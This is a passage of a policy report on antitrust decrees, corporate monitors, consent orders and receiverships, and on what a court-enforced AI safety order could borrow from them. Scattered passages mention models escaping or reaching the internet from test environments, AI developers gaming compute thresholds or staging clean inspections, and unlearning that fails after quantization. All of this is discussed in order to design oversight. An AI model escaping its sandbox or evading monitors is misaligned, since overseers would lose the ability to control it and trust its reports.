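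It is harder to say whether this opened the market. Windows still ran on about nine in ten personal computers in 2011. Microsoft's browser had lost roughly half of its near-total share since 2003, mostly to Firefox and Google's Chrome. Supporters of the decree argue that without it Microsoft would have used its old tactics against Google, which is plausible but can't be tested. European regulators were also fining Microsoft hundreds of millions of euros over similar protocol information, so some of the pressure to finish the documents came from them.

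### Google search

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements beside the results. Google had paid Apple, Mozilla, Samsung, Verizon and others to make it their default search engine, spending about $26 billion in 2021. According to the California Lawyers Association, these contracts locked up the main ways of reaching users and gave Google an enormous advantage in scale over competitors such as Bing and DuckDuckGo. Scale matters because a search engine improves by learning which results people click on.

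In September 2025 Mehta refused the government's requests for a sale of Chrome and possibly, later, of the Android operating system, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025) summarises. He also refused to stop Google from paying for default placement, because that would have hurt Apple, Mozilla and other companies that had broken no law. The main terms he did order are in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025):

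- Google may not make a phone maker take its search, browser or AI apps as the price of getting its other apps, and default contracts can last no more than a year.
- Google must give approved competitors basic data about its index of the web, and must share some data on how people use its search engine at least twice.
- For five years, approved competitors can buy search results from Google, for up to 40% of their US queries at first and a shrinking share after that.
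- Google must report changes to its auctions for text advertisements.

The judgment lasts six years.

Generative AI played little part in the 2023 liability trial but was central to the 2025 remedies hearing. It led Mehta to broaden his order, so the limits on contracts also cover Google's Gemini chatbot and AI companies can apply for the search data. It also made him more cautious. He thought AI companies, which had money and popular products, could already challenge Google better than any traditional search company had in decades, so a break-up seemed less necessary.

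Mehta acknowledged this uncertainty, writing that the case required him to "gaze into a crystal ball", which was not "exactly a judge's forte" (quoted in Tech Policy Press' *How AI Upended a Historic Antitrust Case Against Google*). He also wrote that judges are "neither economic nor industry experts", according to Rinehart (2025), in *Google Avoids Breakup but Faces New Data Sharing Requirements*. But choosing a mild remedy because the future is uncertain still depends on a prediction about how the market will develop, and Mehta expected AI companies to supply much of the competition that his order did not.

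Critics doubted that Mehta's remedy would work. Sharma (2025), in *US Court's Remedies Not Enough Given Google Can Continue to Pay*, pointed out that Mehta himself expected phone and browser companies to keep choosing Google. ProMarket's *Appraising the Google Search Antitrust Remedies* (2025) defended most of the decision, including the refusal to break up Google, because the remedy suited the violation. In September 2026 a second judge, Leonie Brinkema, also declined to break up Google's advertising technology business. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, complained that both judges found that Google had broken the law but left it able to do so again.

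### A committee that helps to write the rules

Google's technical committee has a wider job than Microsoft's did. It checks compliance and also advises on which companies qualify for Google's data, how to protect users' privacy before Google shares that data, and how quickly competitors must stop relying on Google's results. Mehta's order left many of the hardest questions open, and the committee helps answer them.

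Setting up the committee has been slow. The first three members, Tammy Savage, Gerry Campbell and John Abowd, were in place on January 21, 2026, according to MLex's *US judge signs off on committee overseeing Google search monopolization remedies* (2026). They could not start work properly until March 30. They then had to found a legal entity, hire staff and set up secure computers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026). Mehta had allowed one of the judgment's six years for this setup.

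The same report gives the plaintiffs' account of a small delay. In early April the committee asked Google for its advice on security standards, a list of the relevant laws and an interview with a knowledgeable employee. A month later Google said it had found the right person, but it had not told the committee who. The agreement that would let members see source code was still a draft. The plaintiffs expected competitors to receive data in late autumn 2026 or early winter 2027 at the earliest.

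The limits on contracts needed much less preparation. They took effect on February 3, and the plaintiffs could check one of Google's deals just by getting a copy.

The committee also needs information from Google's competitors, and in May the two sides argued over how much of it Google could see. Google wanted everything the committee had considered before making a recommendation, while the plaintiffs offered only the material the committee had relied on. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order* (2026), Mehta mostly agreed with the plaintiffs, because competitors might say less if they expected Google to read it. In June, however, he said that Google deserved more information about the committee itself and predicted that he could settle future disputes "very quickly", according to May's *US judge in Google search antitrust case wary of technical committee* (2026).

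In August the parties were still negotiating who would bear the legal risk for the committee's staff and where members could work afterwards, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that Google has since told the court that the enforcers' proposed measures go beyond what Mehta ordered. None of these disputes is unreasonable by itself, since a company should be able to ask who is reading its source code and what they will do with it later. But the disputes add up, and each one benefits a company that dislikes the order.

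Google argues in its appeal that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The government wants a tougher remedy, and the states warn that without one Google will be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults" (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Both sides asked the appeals court to hear the case as soon as December 9, so the court had not ruled by early December.

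### Epic v. Apple

Epic Games, which makes the video game *Fortnite*, sued Apple in 2020 over the rules of the iPhone's App Store. Apple took up to 30% of what users spent inside apps and did not let developers tell them about cheaper ways to pay. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who later presided over Musk's case against OpenAI, rejected most of Epic's claims in 2021. But she found that the ban on telling users violated California's unfair competition law. Under her short injunction, Apple could not prohibit developers from including buttons or links to other ways of paying.

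The injunction took effect in January 2024, after the appeals. Apple allowed the links and introduced a 27% commission on purchases made through them. It also restricted where the links could appear and showed users a full-screen warning before they left the app.

By May 2024, only 34 of about 136,000 developers had applied to include a link to outside payment, because using one could cost them more than Apple's fee for purchases inside the app. On a $10 purchase inside an app, Apple took up to $3. If the user followed a link and paid elsewhere, Apple took $2.70 and a card processor charging a common rate of 2.9% plus 30 cents took another 59 cents, for a total of $3.29.

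Apple could say that it had obeyed the injunction, which did not mention commissions, because it
 allowed links, even though its plan made them pointless. To find out whether Apple intended this, Gonzalez Rogers held hearings and made the company hand over internal documents about how it had chosen the plan. In April 2025 she ruled that Apple had deliberately defied her. The documents showed that managers had understood what she wanted and had repeatedly chosen the option that would most discourage competition. She found that a finance executive had lied under oath, and asked federal prosecutors to consider a criminal case. She also barred Apple from charging any commission on purchases through links.

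The appeals court upheld the contempt finding in December 2025 but thought a ban on all commissions went too far. Apple could charge for costs "genuinely and reasonably necessary" to coordinate the links, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *Epic v. Apple*. Gonzalez Rogers would have to set the amount. Justice Elena Kagan refused to pause the ruling in May 2026, as North Carolina Lawyers Weekly's *9th U.S. Circuit Court of Appeals upheld contempt ruling* (2026) reports. But in June the Supreme Court agreed to hear Apple's appeal on only one legal question, according to iClarified's *Supreme Court to Hear Apple's Appeal of App Store Contempt Ruling* (2026).

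Apple argues that a judge should not punish a company for violating the "spirit" of an injunction, according to Law360's *Apple Urges High Court To Nix App Store Contempt Order*. In an earlier filing, Apple (2026) argued that contempt requires clear notice of the specific conduct the order forbids. The argument has some force, since the same principle saved NYNEX. But if Apple wins a broad ruling, every well-advised defendant will look for conduct its order does not mention. Levytam (2026), in *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal*, reports that thirty-two states, the District of Columbia, and companies including Microsoft and Spotify have backed Epic. The Supreme Court appears not to have made a decision by early December.

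The ruling could matter a great deal to an order limiting AI training. If a judge required an evaluator's approval for training runs above 10²⁶ operations, OpenAI could train several models just below that limit and combine them into one system. This would comply with the order's wording, but if its purpose also counts, the judge could hold OpenAI in contempt, even though its engineers might honestly not have known where the boundary was. A judge can reduce this problem by stating the order's purpose, requiring the company to submit its compliance plan beforehand, and demanding the internal documents behind that plan. Apple's plan ran for more than a year before Gonzalez Rogers stopped it, and an advance review would have caught the 27% fee.

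### What could a safety order borrow?

Microsoft's committee offers the most useful method, because its engineers tested the documents by trying to use them. A committee at an AI developer could check the company's test environments the same way. The developer would describe its safeguards, and outside engineers would rebuild the environment from the description and try to break out of it. They would probably learn more this way than by interviewing the security team at length. They would still depend on the developer to fix what they found, as Microsoft's committee depended on Microsoft.

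Greene's waivers show the risk of requiring a judge to approve each new model. Requests would soon back up, and competitors would have a strong incentive to file objections. An order that lists the conditions for going ahead, as the 1996 Act did for long distance, would leave fewer decisions to the judge.

In all four cases, competitors and customers noticed the violations, lost money from them and could afford lawyers. A court enforcing an AI safety order would mostly lack that help.

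| Case | Who had a reason to complain | What outsiders could measure | Nearest equivalent in AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell System | Long-distance carriers and equipment makers | Market shares and call prices | None |
| Microsoft | Makers of server software | Whether software written from the documents worked | Whether outside engineers can break out of a rebuilt test environment |
| Google search | Search and AI companies | Contract terms, data received, new competitors | Incident records shared with outside researchers |
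| Epic v. Apple | App developers | Fees, and how many developers used links | How often a safety test delays a model |

MCI knew at once when AT&T gave it a bad connection, but only OpenAI's employees can tell whether the company skipped a test on an unreleased model. A safety order would therefore need to let them speak to the committee in confidence. Mehta's concern about frightening off Google's competitors would apply even more strongly to people whose jobs are at risk.

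Success would also be much harder to measure than under the Bell decree, which was meant to bring in competitors that anyone could count. A safety order is meant to prevent events that may never have happened anyway. Suppose that a developer has a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year and that a court order cuts this to 0.5%. That would be an excellent result, but the chance of ten years without a disaster would rise only from about 90% to 95%. A decade without one would therefore be likely with or without the order. The company would then call the supervision unnecessary, the plaintiffs would call it a success, and the judge would have little evidence to decide who was right.

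A judge could look at smaller incidents instead, such as models reaching the internet from a test environment. These are common enough to count, but the company finds and reports most of them. If the number of reported incidents doubled in the first year of an order, the models might have become more dangerous, or the company might have started looking harder.

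## Do consent orders and outside monitors change how companies behave?

A monitor who looked for incidents independently could help settle that doubt. Federal agencies and courts have sent outsiders to monitor Facebook, the California utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) and many other companies, with fairly discouraging results. Monitors who do their own testing often find real problems, but companies have often been slow to fix them.

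### How a monitorship works

Most corporate monitorships come from settlements. In a federal criminal case, prosecutors may sign a deferred prosecution agreement, in which they file a charge but agree to drop it if the company keeps to its terms for a few years. If the prosecutors want a monitor, the company usually nominates about three candidates, often former prosecutors, and the Justice Department picks one. If a judge supervises the case, the judge appoints the monitor or approves the parties' choice. The company nearly always pays, and a large monitorship can cost tens of millions of dollars.

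The work usually goes like this:

1. The monitor writes a plan, and the company and the government comment on it.
2. The company opens its documents, staff and sites to the monitor, apart from confidential legal advice.
3. The monitor tests whether the company's controls work and writes a report with recommendations.
4. The company adopts each recommendation or proposes another way to achieve the same thing.
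5. The monitor comes back, often once a year, to see what has changed.

A monitor who finds a breach reports it to the prosecutors, the agency or the judge, but cannot fine anyone. Those officials can extend the monitorship, revive the charge, start contempt proceedings or do nothing, so the monitor's power depends on whether they act.

Monitors depend heavily on the company's cooperation. Princess Cruise Lines, part of the Carnival group, admitted in 2016 that it had illegally dumped oily waste at sea. A court put it on probation for five years, with outside auditors inspecting the group's ships and a monitor overseeing the programme. In 2019 the company admitted that it had sent its own teams aboard ahead of the auditors to prevent bad findings, and it paid another $20 million in penalties. An AI developer that knew when inspectors were coming could tidy up its test environments in the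 same way, so a monitor would need unannounced visits and logs that the company can't edit.

A monitor's remit is often narrow because it covers only what the settlement or judgment covers. The usual argument for this limit is that a wide remit would let an outsider look into any part of the business at the company's expense. Apple made this complaint after a judge found in 2013 that it had conspired to raise e-book prices. The monitor's job was to review Apple's antitrust policies and training, but the company objected to his rate of $1,100 an hour and his requests to interview senior executives. An appeals court kept him in place.

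Monitors' reports are often secret, too. HSBC, a British bank, accepted a monitor in 2012 after admitting failures that let drug cartels launder money through it. A customer asked to see the monitor's report, and in 2016 the trial judge ordered the release of a redacted version. An appeals court reversed the order the following year. Defenders of secrecy argue that employees speak more freely in private and that a list of a bank's weaknesses would help criminals. At an AI company, these would be good reasons to withhold the details of how a model escaped from a sandbox, but they wouldn't justify keeping the escape secret.

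### Facebook under two orders

Facebook's 2012 consent order with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) followed allegations that the company had made public some information users thought was private. Facebook paid no penalty, but it had to maintain a privacy programme for 20 years and hire an outside assessor, the FTC's version of a monitor, to report on the programme every two years. Facebook chose and paid the assessor, the accounting firm PwC.

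PwC, the outside assessor, concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working well enough in the two years to February 2017. But by then a researcher's quiz app had collected data on up to 87 million people, most of whom had never used it, and the researcher had passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook had known about the transfer since December 2015. Journalists, not PwC, revealed the full scale to the public in 2018. PwC had mostly checked whether Facebook was operating the controls it had described, and a company can pass that check even if its rules for apps allow user data to get out.

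The FTC then alleged that Facebook had violated the 2012 order, which led to a $5 billion penalty and a new order (Appel 2023). The FTC and Facebook agreed on the terms in July 2019, and the new order took effect in April 2020 after a judge approved it. The penalty was about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue. Two of the five commissioners voted against the deal, partly because they thought it did too little to change Facebook's business.

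The new order was much stricter about process. Facebook had to review the privacy risks of every new or modified product before launch and document how it would reduce them, according to SC Media. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had to personally certify compliance. The FTC gained the right to approve the assessor, who could no longer rely mainly on what managers asserted.

The next assessor, the consulting firm Protiviti, found much more. According to the American Action Forum, a think tank, its first report, in 2021, identified weaknesses in many of the areas it covered, which included staff training, security and incident management. In a letter urging the FTC to act on the assessment, EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, quotes Protiviti as saying that the programme needed "substantial additional work". But Facebook had fixed some of the practices behind the penalty. MLex's *Redacted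 Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance* reports that the company now obtained consent for facial recognition and had stopped using phone numbers provided for security to target advertising.

Facebook's privacy chief, Michel Protti, told MLex that, under the order, the first six-month review of a 20-year programme was meant to identify gaps. His reply is reasonable, but outsiders could not judge how serious the gaps were because Facebook had forced the FTC to black out large parts of the reports. Facebook relied on a 2019 Supreme Court decision that protects companies' confidential information.

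In May 2023 the FTC alleged that Meta, formerly Facebook, had broken the new order as well. Among other things, it alleged that Meta had let app developers keep receiving some users' data until mid-2020, after promising in 2018 to cut them off, JD Supra reports. The company had disclosed that problem itself. The FTC also cited the assessor's findings. Meta replied that the FTC had acted just before the assessor was due to report on two years of improvements, and that its spending on privacy since 2019 would reach $5 billion by the end of the year, according to Fortune (2023).

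The FTC wanted to bar Meta from launching any new or modified product until the assessor confirmed in writing that Meta's privacy programme had no material gaps. This would have given the assessor a veto much like the one an independent evaluator might have over OpenAI's models. Meta challenged the FTC's authority in court, and its formal opposition, Meta (2024), ran to 179 pages. As of early December 2026, the FTC does not appear to have adopted the proposal, more than three years after making it and five years after the assessor found the gaps.

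### Meta's settlement over teenagers

The most recent large example is the Meta settlement, which the eight state suits against OpenAI echo. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers entered it as a consent decree on August 26, 2026, about a week into a trial over whether Meta had designed Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children. Meta denied wrongdoing.

Reports of the cost range from $12 billion to $18 billion. California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) gives a maximum of $17 billion over ten years. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, used the settlement's exhibits to work out the sums:

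| Payment | Guaranteed ($ million) | Maximum ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten yearly instalments | 11,657 | 16,681 |
| Settlement of older complaints about sharing Facebook users' data | 459 | 459 |
| States' legal and investigation costs | 75 | 75 |
| Total | 12,191 | 17,215 |

Meta's own figure of $18 billion apparently includes Texas, according to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026). Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion (The Texas Tribune, 2026). *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) also reaches about $18 billion by adding the two deals.

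The conduct terms are unusually specific. Unless a parent agrees otherwise, users under 18 get two hours a day and no access between midnight and 6 am. Meta must hide the number of likes from them, block filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. The two-hour limit excludes messaging and videos of at least 22 minutes. The Daily Journal reported that Gonzalez Rogers worried about ways around the parental controls but largely supported the deal.

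Under Meta's settlement over teen social media, the company and a committee of up to six attorneys general's offices jointly choose an independent auditor. The auditor can see raw data and internal messages, interview staff and take concerns straight to the states (Bansal and Hendrix 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must write a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding. The states apparently have to keep the reports confidential. The audits and the main time limits last five years, though the time limits would extend to ten if Meta's competitors adopted similar ones.

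The national settlement with Meta includes an independent auditor, which New Mexico could not get in its own case against the company, according to Swift (2026), *Independent auditor overseeing US Meta compliance seen as linchpin to deal*. The state had asked for an independent monitor, KANW reported in *New Mexico judge orders Meta to pay $567M* (2026). New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) followed a seven-week jury trial and nearly three weeks of hearings before a judge. The state did win terms that the national settlement lacks, including a ban on romantic or sexualised chatbot conversations with minors, its attorney general said in Gioino (2026), *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*. The negotiated settlement thus provides better oversight of compliance, though its rules are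 weaker in some areas than those New Mexico won by going to trial.

The settlement sets a maximum error rate, which would be useful in an AI case. If Meta uses a licensed age-checking tool, then within a year the tool may misclassify no more than 3% of 13- to 15-year-olds as adults, and an accredited outside laboratory must test it annually. A judge could set a similar limit on how often software meant to detect a model leaving its sandbox fails to do so, and testers could measure the failure rate by staging escapes. The result would be less reliable than an age test because a capable model might escape in a way the testers hadn't thought of.

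The other is a condition about competitors. Meta's limits become stricter if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept equivalent ones, and Meta pays the states another $5 billion if competitors also have to make comparable payments. An AI developer could similarly accept a modest limit now and a stricter one that begins when its main competitors are bound too. That would answer much of OpenAI's complaint about being regulated alone, but one competitor could keep the weaker limit in force by refusing to be bound.

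It is too early to know whether the settlement is working. Meta has until late December to introduce reminders to take a break, and until about late February 2027 to make many of the other changes.

### PG&E's five years on probation

PG&E supplies gas and electricity to about 16 million Californians. In 2010 one of its gas pipelines exploded in San Bruno, near San Francisco, and killed eight people. A jury convicted the company of breaking pipeline safety laws and obstructing the investigation. In January 2017 a judge fined it $3 million, the legal maximum, and put it on probation for five years with a monitor. Probation gives a judge more power than most consent decrees do, because the judge can add conditions without the company's agreement.

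The case passed to Judge William Alsup, and wildfires soon became a more urgent danger than pipelines. In November 2018 a worn metal hook on an old PG&E transmission line broke and started the Camp Fire, which destroyed the town of Paradise. PG&E later pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter.

In January 2019 Alsup proposed that PG&E reinspect its entire electrical grid and remove every tree that could fall on a line before the summer. PG&E replied that this would cost $75 billion to $150 billion and require about 650,000 workers. Those figures may have been inflated, but Alsup had no quick way to produce better ones. In April he imposed milder conditions. PG&E had to obey existing laws on clearing trees, meet the targets in its own wildfire plan and pay no dividends until it complied with the clearance rules. The monitor's team would make surprise inspections.

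The inspections found many dangerous trees that PG&E's contractors had missed. In 2020 Alsup pressed the company to keep better records of the age of its equipment and to employ its own inspectors to check the contractors' work. But the fires continued. A leaning pine that an inspector had apparently marked for removal in 2018 fell on a line in September 2020 and started the Zogg Fire, which killed four people. In July 2021 another tree started the Dixie Fire, which burned nearly a million acres.

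PG&E also did much of the work in the wrong places. State regulators found that less than 5% of its enhanced tree clearing in 2020 was on the 20 power lines it had ranked as most dangerous. A company can meet a target measured in miles by clearing the easier miles first. Similarly, if an order only counted safety tests, an AI developer could comply by running easier tests that didn't cover the most serious dangers.

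When the probation ended in January 2022, Alsup wrote that he had failed to rehabilitate the company. By his count, it had started at least 31 wildfires during its five years on probation and killed 113 people. He called it "a continuing menace to California", but he could not extend the probation because five years was the legal limit.

His verdict may be slightly too harsh on the supervision, since drought had made fires much more likely and nobody knows how many more trees would have fallen without the inspections. A technical change seems to have helped most. After the Dixie Fire, PG&E adjusted its equipment to cut the power within a tenth of a second when something touched a line. The company says that fires on lines with the new settings were 68% below the 2018 to 2020 average in 2022. It then ended the enhanced tree-clearing programme, which it considered less effective. So the plan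 that Alsup had made binding was probably not the best way to prevent fires, and engineers who understood the grid found a better one.

### Boeing without a monitor

Boeing, by contrast, was not given an independent monitor. After the two 737 MAX crashes, prosecutors charged it with conspiring to deceive the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about the software involved. In January 2021 it signed a three-year deferred prosecution agreement worth $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines. The Justice Department let Boeing report on its own progress, arguing that the misconduct had not been widespread and that senior managers had not taken part.

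The door-panel blowout of January 2024 happened two days before the agreement was due to expire. In May the department found that Boeing had breached it by failing to run an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing disputed the finding, but in July it agreed to plead guilty, pay another $243.6 million and accept a monitor for three years.

Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea in December 2024. He objected that the department would consider diversity when choosing the monitor and that the court would have too little say in the choice or in whether Boeing followed the monitor's advice. The department then negotiated a new agreement, in which Boeing would hire a compliance consultant instead of a monitor, and asked O'Connor to dismiss the charge. He did so in November 2025, writing that the deal did not hold Boeing accountable enough to protect passengers but that he had no power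 to refuse.

A monitor appointed under Boeing's 2021 agreement probably would not have prevented the blowout, because the agreement was about honesty towards regulators. The bolts were missing because workers had taken them out to repair some rivets, and nobody had recorded the removal. A monitor reviewing anti-fraud training would have had no reason to check that work. The FAA did have authority over manufacturing, and after the accident it limited production of the 737 MAX to 38 a month until quality improved. No such agency oversees AI training, so a monitor's remit at an AI developer would have to include the technical work from the beginning.

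### Orders to delete a model

The FTC has another remedy that needs less supervision, at least in theory. If a company trained a model on data it had no right to use, the FTC can require the company to delete the model as well as the data. Otherwise the company would keep most of the benefit of breaking the law.

The FTC alleged that Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition without properly telling them and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. A 2021 order required the company to delete the photos, the facial measurements taken from them, and any models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" with them. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, paid $1.5 million and agreed to delete algorithms built on data from children under 13 who had used its weight-loss app without their parents' permission.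 Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain whose facial recognition had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, agreed to a similar requirement in 2023. It also had to tell other companies to delete what they had received from it and could not use facial recognition for surveillance for five years.

The main evidence that a company has complied with an order to delete a model is its own sworn statement. A false statement is a crime, and the FTC can ask for records or question employees, but nobody can prove that no copy exists. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a consumer hard drive. An inspector can more easily confirm that a company has stopped offering a model to customers than that it has erased every backup.

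Deletion would be far more drastic at a frontier developer. If OpenAI trained a model partly on the children's data at issue in the states' suits, an order worded like Everalbum's would cover the whole model, even if the children's conversations were a tiny fraction of the training data. It might also cover later models trained on that model's answers. A judge would probably be reluctant to destroy a model worth billions of dollars over a small share of its data, and might order the company to remove only that data's influence.

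That is difficult as well. "Unlearning" methods adjust a trained model so that it no longer reproduces certain material. Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested methods that try to preserve the model's other abilities. The models retained 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to have lost, and 83% after the researchers compressed them to lower numerical precision, a routine step that makes a model cheaper to run. An inspector who tested only the uncompressed models would have greatly underestimated how much knowledge remained.

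Private plaintiffs have also asked for deletion. The New York Times requested the destruction of OpenAI's models in its 2023 copyright suit. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors required it to destroy the pirated books it had downloaded but let it keep its models. Deletion is also limited as a safety remedy because it depends on how the company got the data, so it would not apply to a very dangerous model trained entirely on lawful data.

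### Do monitors reduce repeat offences?

There is little systematic evidence on whether consent orders and outside monitors change how companies behave. The Justice Department said in 2022 that between 10% and 20% of its large corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had settled before. That shows reoffending is common, but the figure does not separate companies that had monitors from those without. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the department had no way of measuring whether its agreements worked.

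Comparing reoffending rates at companies with and without monitors would be misleading, because prosecutors tend to give monitors to the worst companies. Suppose that 30% of companies with monitors reoffend and 15% of those without do. Monitors would look harmful, even if 45% of the monitored companies would have reoffended without them. Monitors also uncover offences that would otherwise stay hidden, so a good monitor can make a company's record look worse.

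Research on police departments offers more direct evidence. In *Going Local*, Goh (2020) compared killings by police in places where the Justice Department had intervened and places where it had not. Agreements with a court-appointed monitor were associated with about 29% fewer deaths, while investigations alone showed no comparable drop. The Justice Department did not choose the cities at random, so something else may explain part of the difference. Police departments also don't face pressure from competitors or shareholders, so companies may respond differently.

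The best experiment, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013), tested auditors' incentives at 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. The plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who reported suspiciously many readings just below the legal limit. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated some of their measurements, and in the second year accurate auditors earned more.

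Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit. The plants also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest ones. Because the researchers changed several things at once, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the payment method and how much from the repeated measurements.

Smokestack readings are much simpler than evaluations of an AI model, but a court could copy the design for AI developers. The developer would pay into a fund, the judge would draw an evaluator at random from an approved list, and a second team would rerun a sample of the tests. The list might be very short, because few organisations can test a frontier model and many of those already work with the companies they would judge.

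## How does a receivership work, and could one run an AI company?

If a company keeps ignoring what monitors and evaluators find, a judge can transfer control from its managers to a receiver. American judges have appointed receivers, or managers with similar powers, to run prison health care, jails and water systems, as well as many fraudulent or failing businesses. No court appears to have appointed one to run an AI developer.

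### Two kinds of receiver

Most receivers look after property. A lender or regulator asks for one when it suspects that the people running a business will hide or waste what is left. The receiver first secures the money. The receiver in Gray Reed's *Ninth Quarterly Report* (2026), for example, had to "take custody, control, and possession" of the property, and contacted the banks that held the deposits. A receivership can take years even when its aim is simple. Lee was still accounting for 22 entities in a Florida securities case more than two years after a judge appointed her (*Receiver's Ninth Interim Report*, 2026).

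A receiver appointed to reform an institution must instead keep it open and make it work better. Judges began using receivers this way during the civil rights era, when some local officials refused to desegregate schools. In 1976 an appeals court approved a temporary receivership of South Boston High School, and a few years later a judge put Alabama's prisons under a receiver.

A receivership for an AI developer would have to both protect property and reform an organization. A thief could copy the company's valuable models, and making those models safer would mean changing how thousands of people work.

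### How a judge appoints one

A court's power to appoint a receiver comes from equity, the branch of law that lets judges shape a remedy when money is not enough. Some statutes, including California's unfair competition law, also grant this power.

The best-documented institutional receivership began with a lawsuit that California prisoners filed in 2001 over their medical care. The state agreed to a consent decree in 2002. It agreed to a second order in 2004, after court experts found many incompetent doctors, but fell far short of complying with it. In June 2005, after six days of hearings, Judge Thelton Henderson announced that he would appoint a receiver.

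His reasons are in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law Re Appointment of Receiver* (2005). Nobody disputed that, on average, a prisoner died needlessly every six to seven days. One expert testified that the prisons used to hire any doctor with "a license, a pulse and a pair of shoes". Four-fifths of the senior management posts in prison health care were vacant.

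Henderson asked seven questions, which courts had developed in earlier cases about public institutions:

1. Is there grave and immediate harm, or a threat of it?
2. Have milder measures failed, or would they be futile?
3. Would insisting on the existing orders lead only to confrontation and delay?
4. Do the current leaders lack the ability to turn things round in a reasonable time?
5. Have they acted in bad faith?
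6. Are they wasting resources?
7. Would a receiver provide a relatively quick and efficient remedy?

The first two matter most. Because the state had admitted that it could not cope, Henderson thought that holding it in contempt would only prolong the crisis and that a special master would be useless. The prisons also could not attract good doctors without usable medical records, or set up those records without good doctors. Legal scholars call this a polycentric problem, meaning that each part of the solution depends on the others. A receiver can work on all the parts at once, which is hard for a judge who issues separate orders.

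California did not oppose the receivership. An AI developer almost certainly would oppose one, and federal law lets a defendant immediately appeal the appointment of a receiver. The developer would also have a better answer than California did to the fourth question, because even its critics would probably concede that it can attract good engineers.

The search for a receiver lasted until February 2006. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Appointing Receiver* (2006) is only nine pages long. Its main terms were:

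- Control. The receiver took over all the powers of the head of the prison department that concerned medical care, and the head could not use them in the meantime.
- Staff and contracts. He could hire, fire and transfer medical staff and renegotiate contracts, including those with unions.
- State law. If a state law or contract clearly blocked him and he had no adequate alternative, he could ask the judge to waive it.
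- Access. He could read every record, visit any prison unannounced and interview staff and prisoners in confidence.
- Immunity. He had the same protection from lawsuits as the court itself.
- Money. The state paid for everything, starting with $750,000 within 30 days.
- Reporting. He sent the judge a report every two months on progress, obstacles and spending.
- Obstruction. Anyone who got in his way risked contempt.

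The receiver soon used the waiver power. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Waiver of Law Re Employee Salaries* (2006), Henderson set aside state rules on the pay of prison medical staff. He could do this because the prisoners' case rested on the US Constitution, which overrides state law. A receiver in a consumer protection case would have no comparable power, and federal law generally requires a federal receiver to follow state law when running a business. The immunity would probably be narrower too, because people can sue over how a federal receiver runs a business, although the business normally pays.

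The receivership would end when Henderson was satisfied that the state had the "will, capacity, and leadership" to provide adequate care. He expected to hand back control in stages.

### California's prisons after twenty years

The first receiver, Robert Sillen, had run a county health system with 6,200 employees and a $1.4 billion budget, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge Names Receiver to Fix Prison Health System*. Henderson replaced him in January 2008 with Clark Kelso, a law professor who had been the state's chief information officer. Kelso still holds the post.

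The worst fight was over the $8 billion Kelso wanted, largely for construction. He asked Henderson to hold state officials in contempt for not paying. The California Attorney General argued in *Redacted Opposition to Motion for Order Adjudging Defendants in Contempt* (2008) that the state's general fund was exhausted. The state then tried and failed to end the receivership. The receiver had no control over overcrowding. It took a separate order from three federal judges, which the Supreme Court upheld in 2011, and changes in state law to bring the number of prisoners down from about 171,000 in 2006 to 92,000 in 2024.

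It is hard to say how many lives the receivership saved. Dannenberg reports in *Of 426 California Prisoner Deaths in 2006, 66 Found to be Preventable* that reviewers classified 18 of that year's deaths as preventable and another 48 as possibly preventable. Prison Legal News reported that reviewers found 35 possibly preventable deaths for 2013. California held about a fifth fewer prisoners by then, so the rate of possibly preventable deaths had fallen only slightly. This comparison leaves out the clearly preventable deaths, where better care should make the most difference. The reviewers also worked for the receivership and may have become stricter.

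The overall death rate has risen. Imai (2025), in *Analysis of 2024 California Correctional Health Care Services Mortality Reviews*, gives these figures:

| Year | Deaths per 100,000, California prisons | Deaths per 100,000, all US state prisons |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 248 | 249 |
| 2013 | 275 | 274 |
| 2019 | 319 | 330 |
| 2022 | 404 | 422 |
| 2024 | 443 | Not available |

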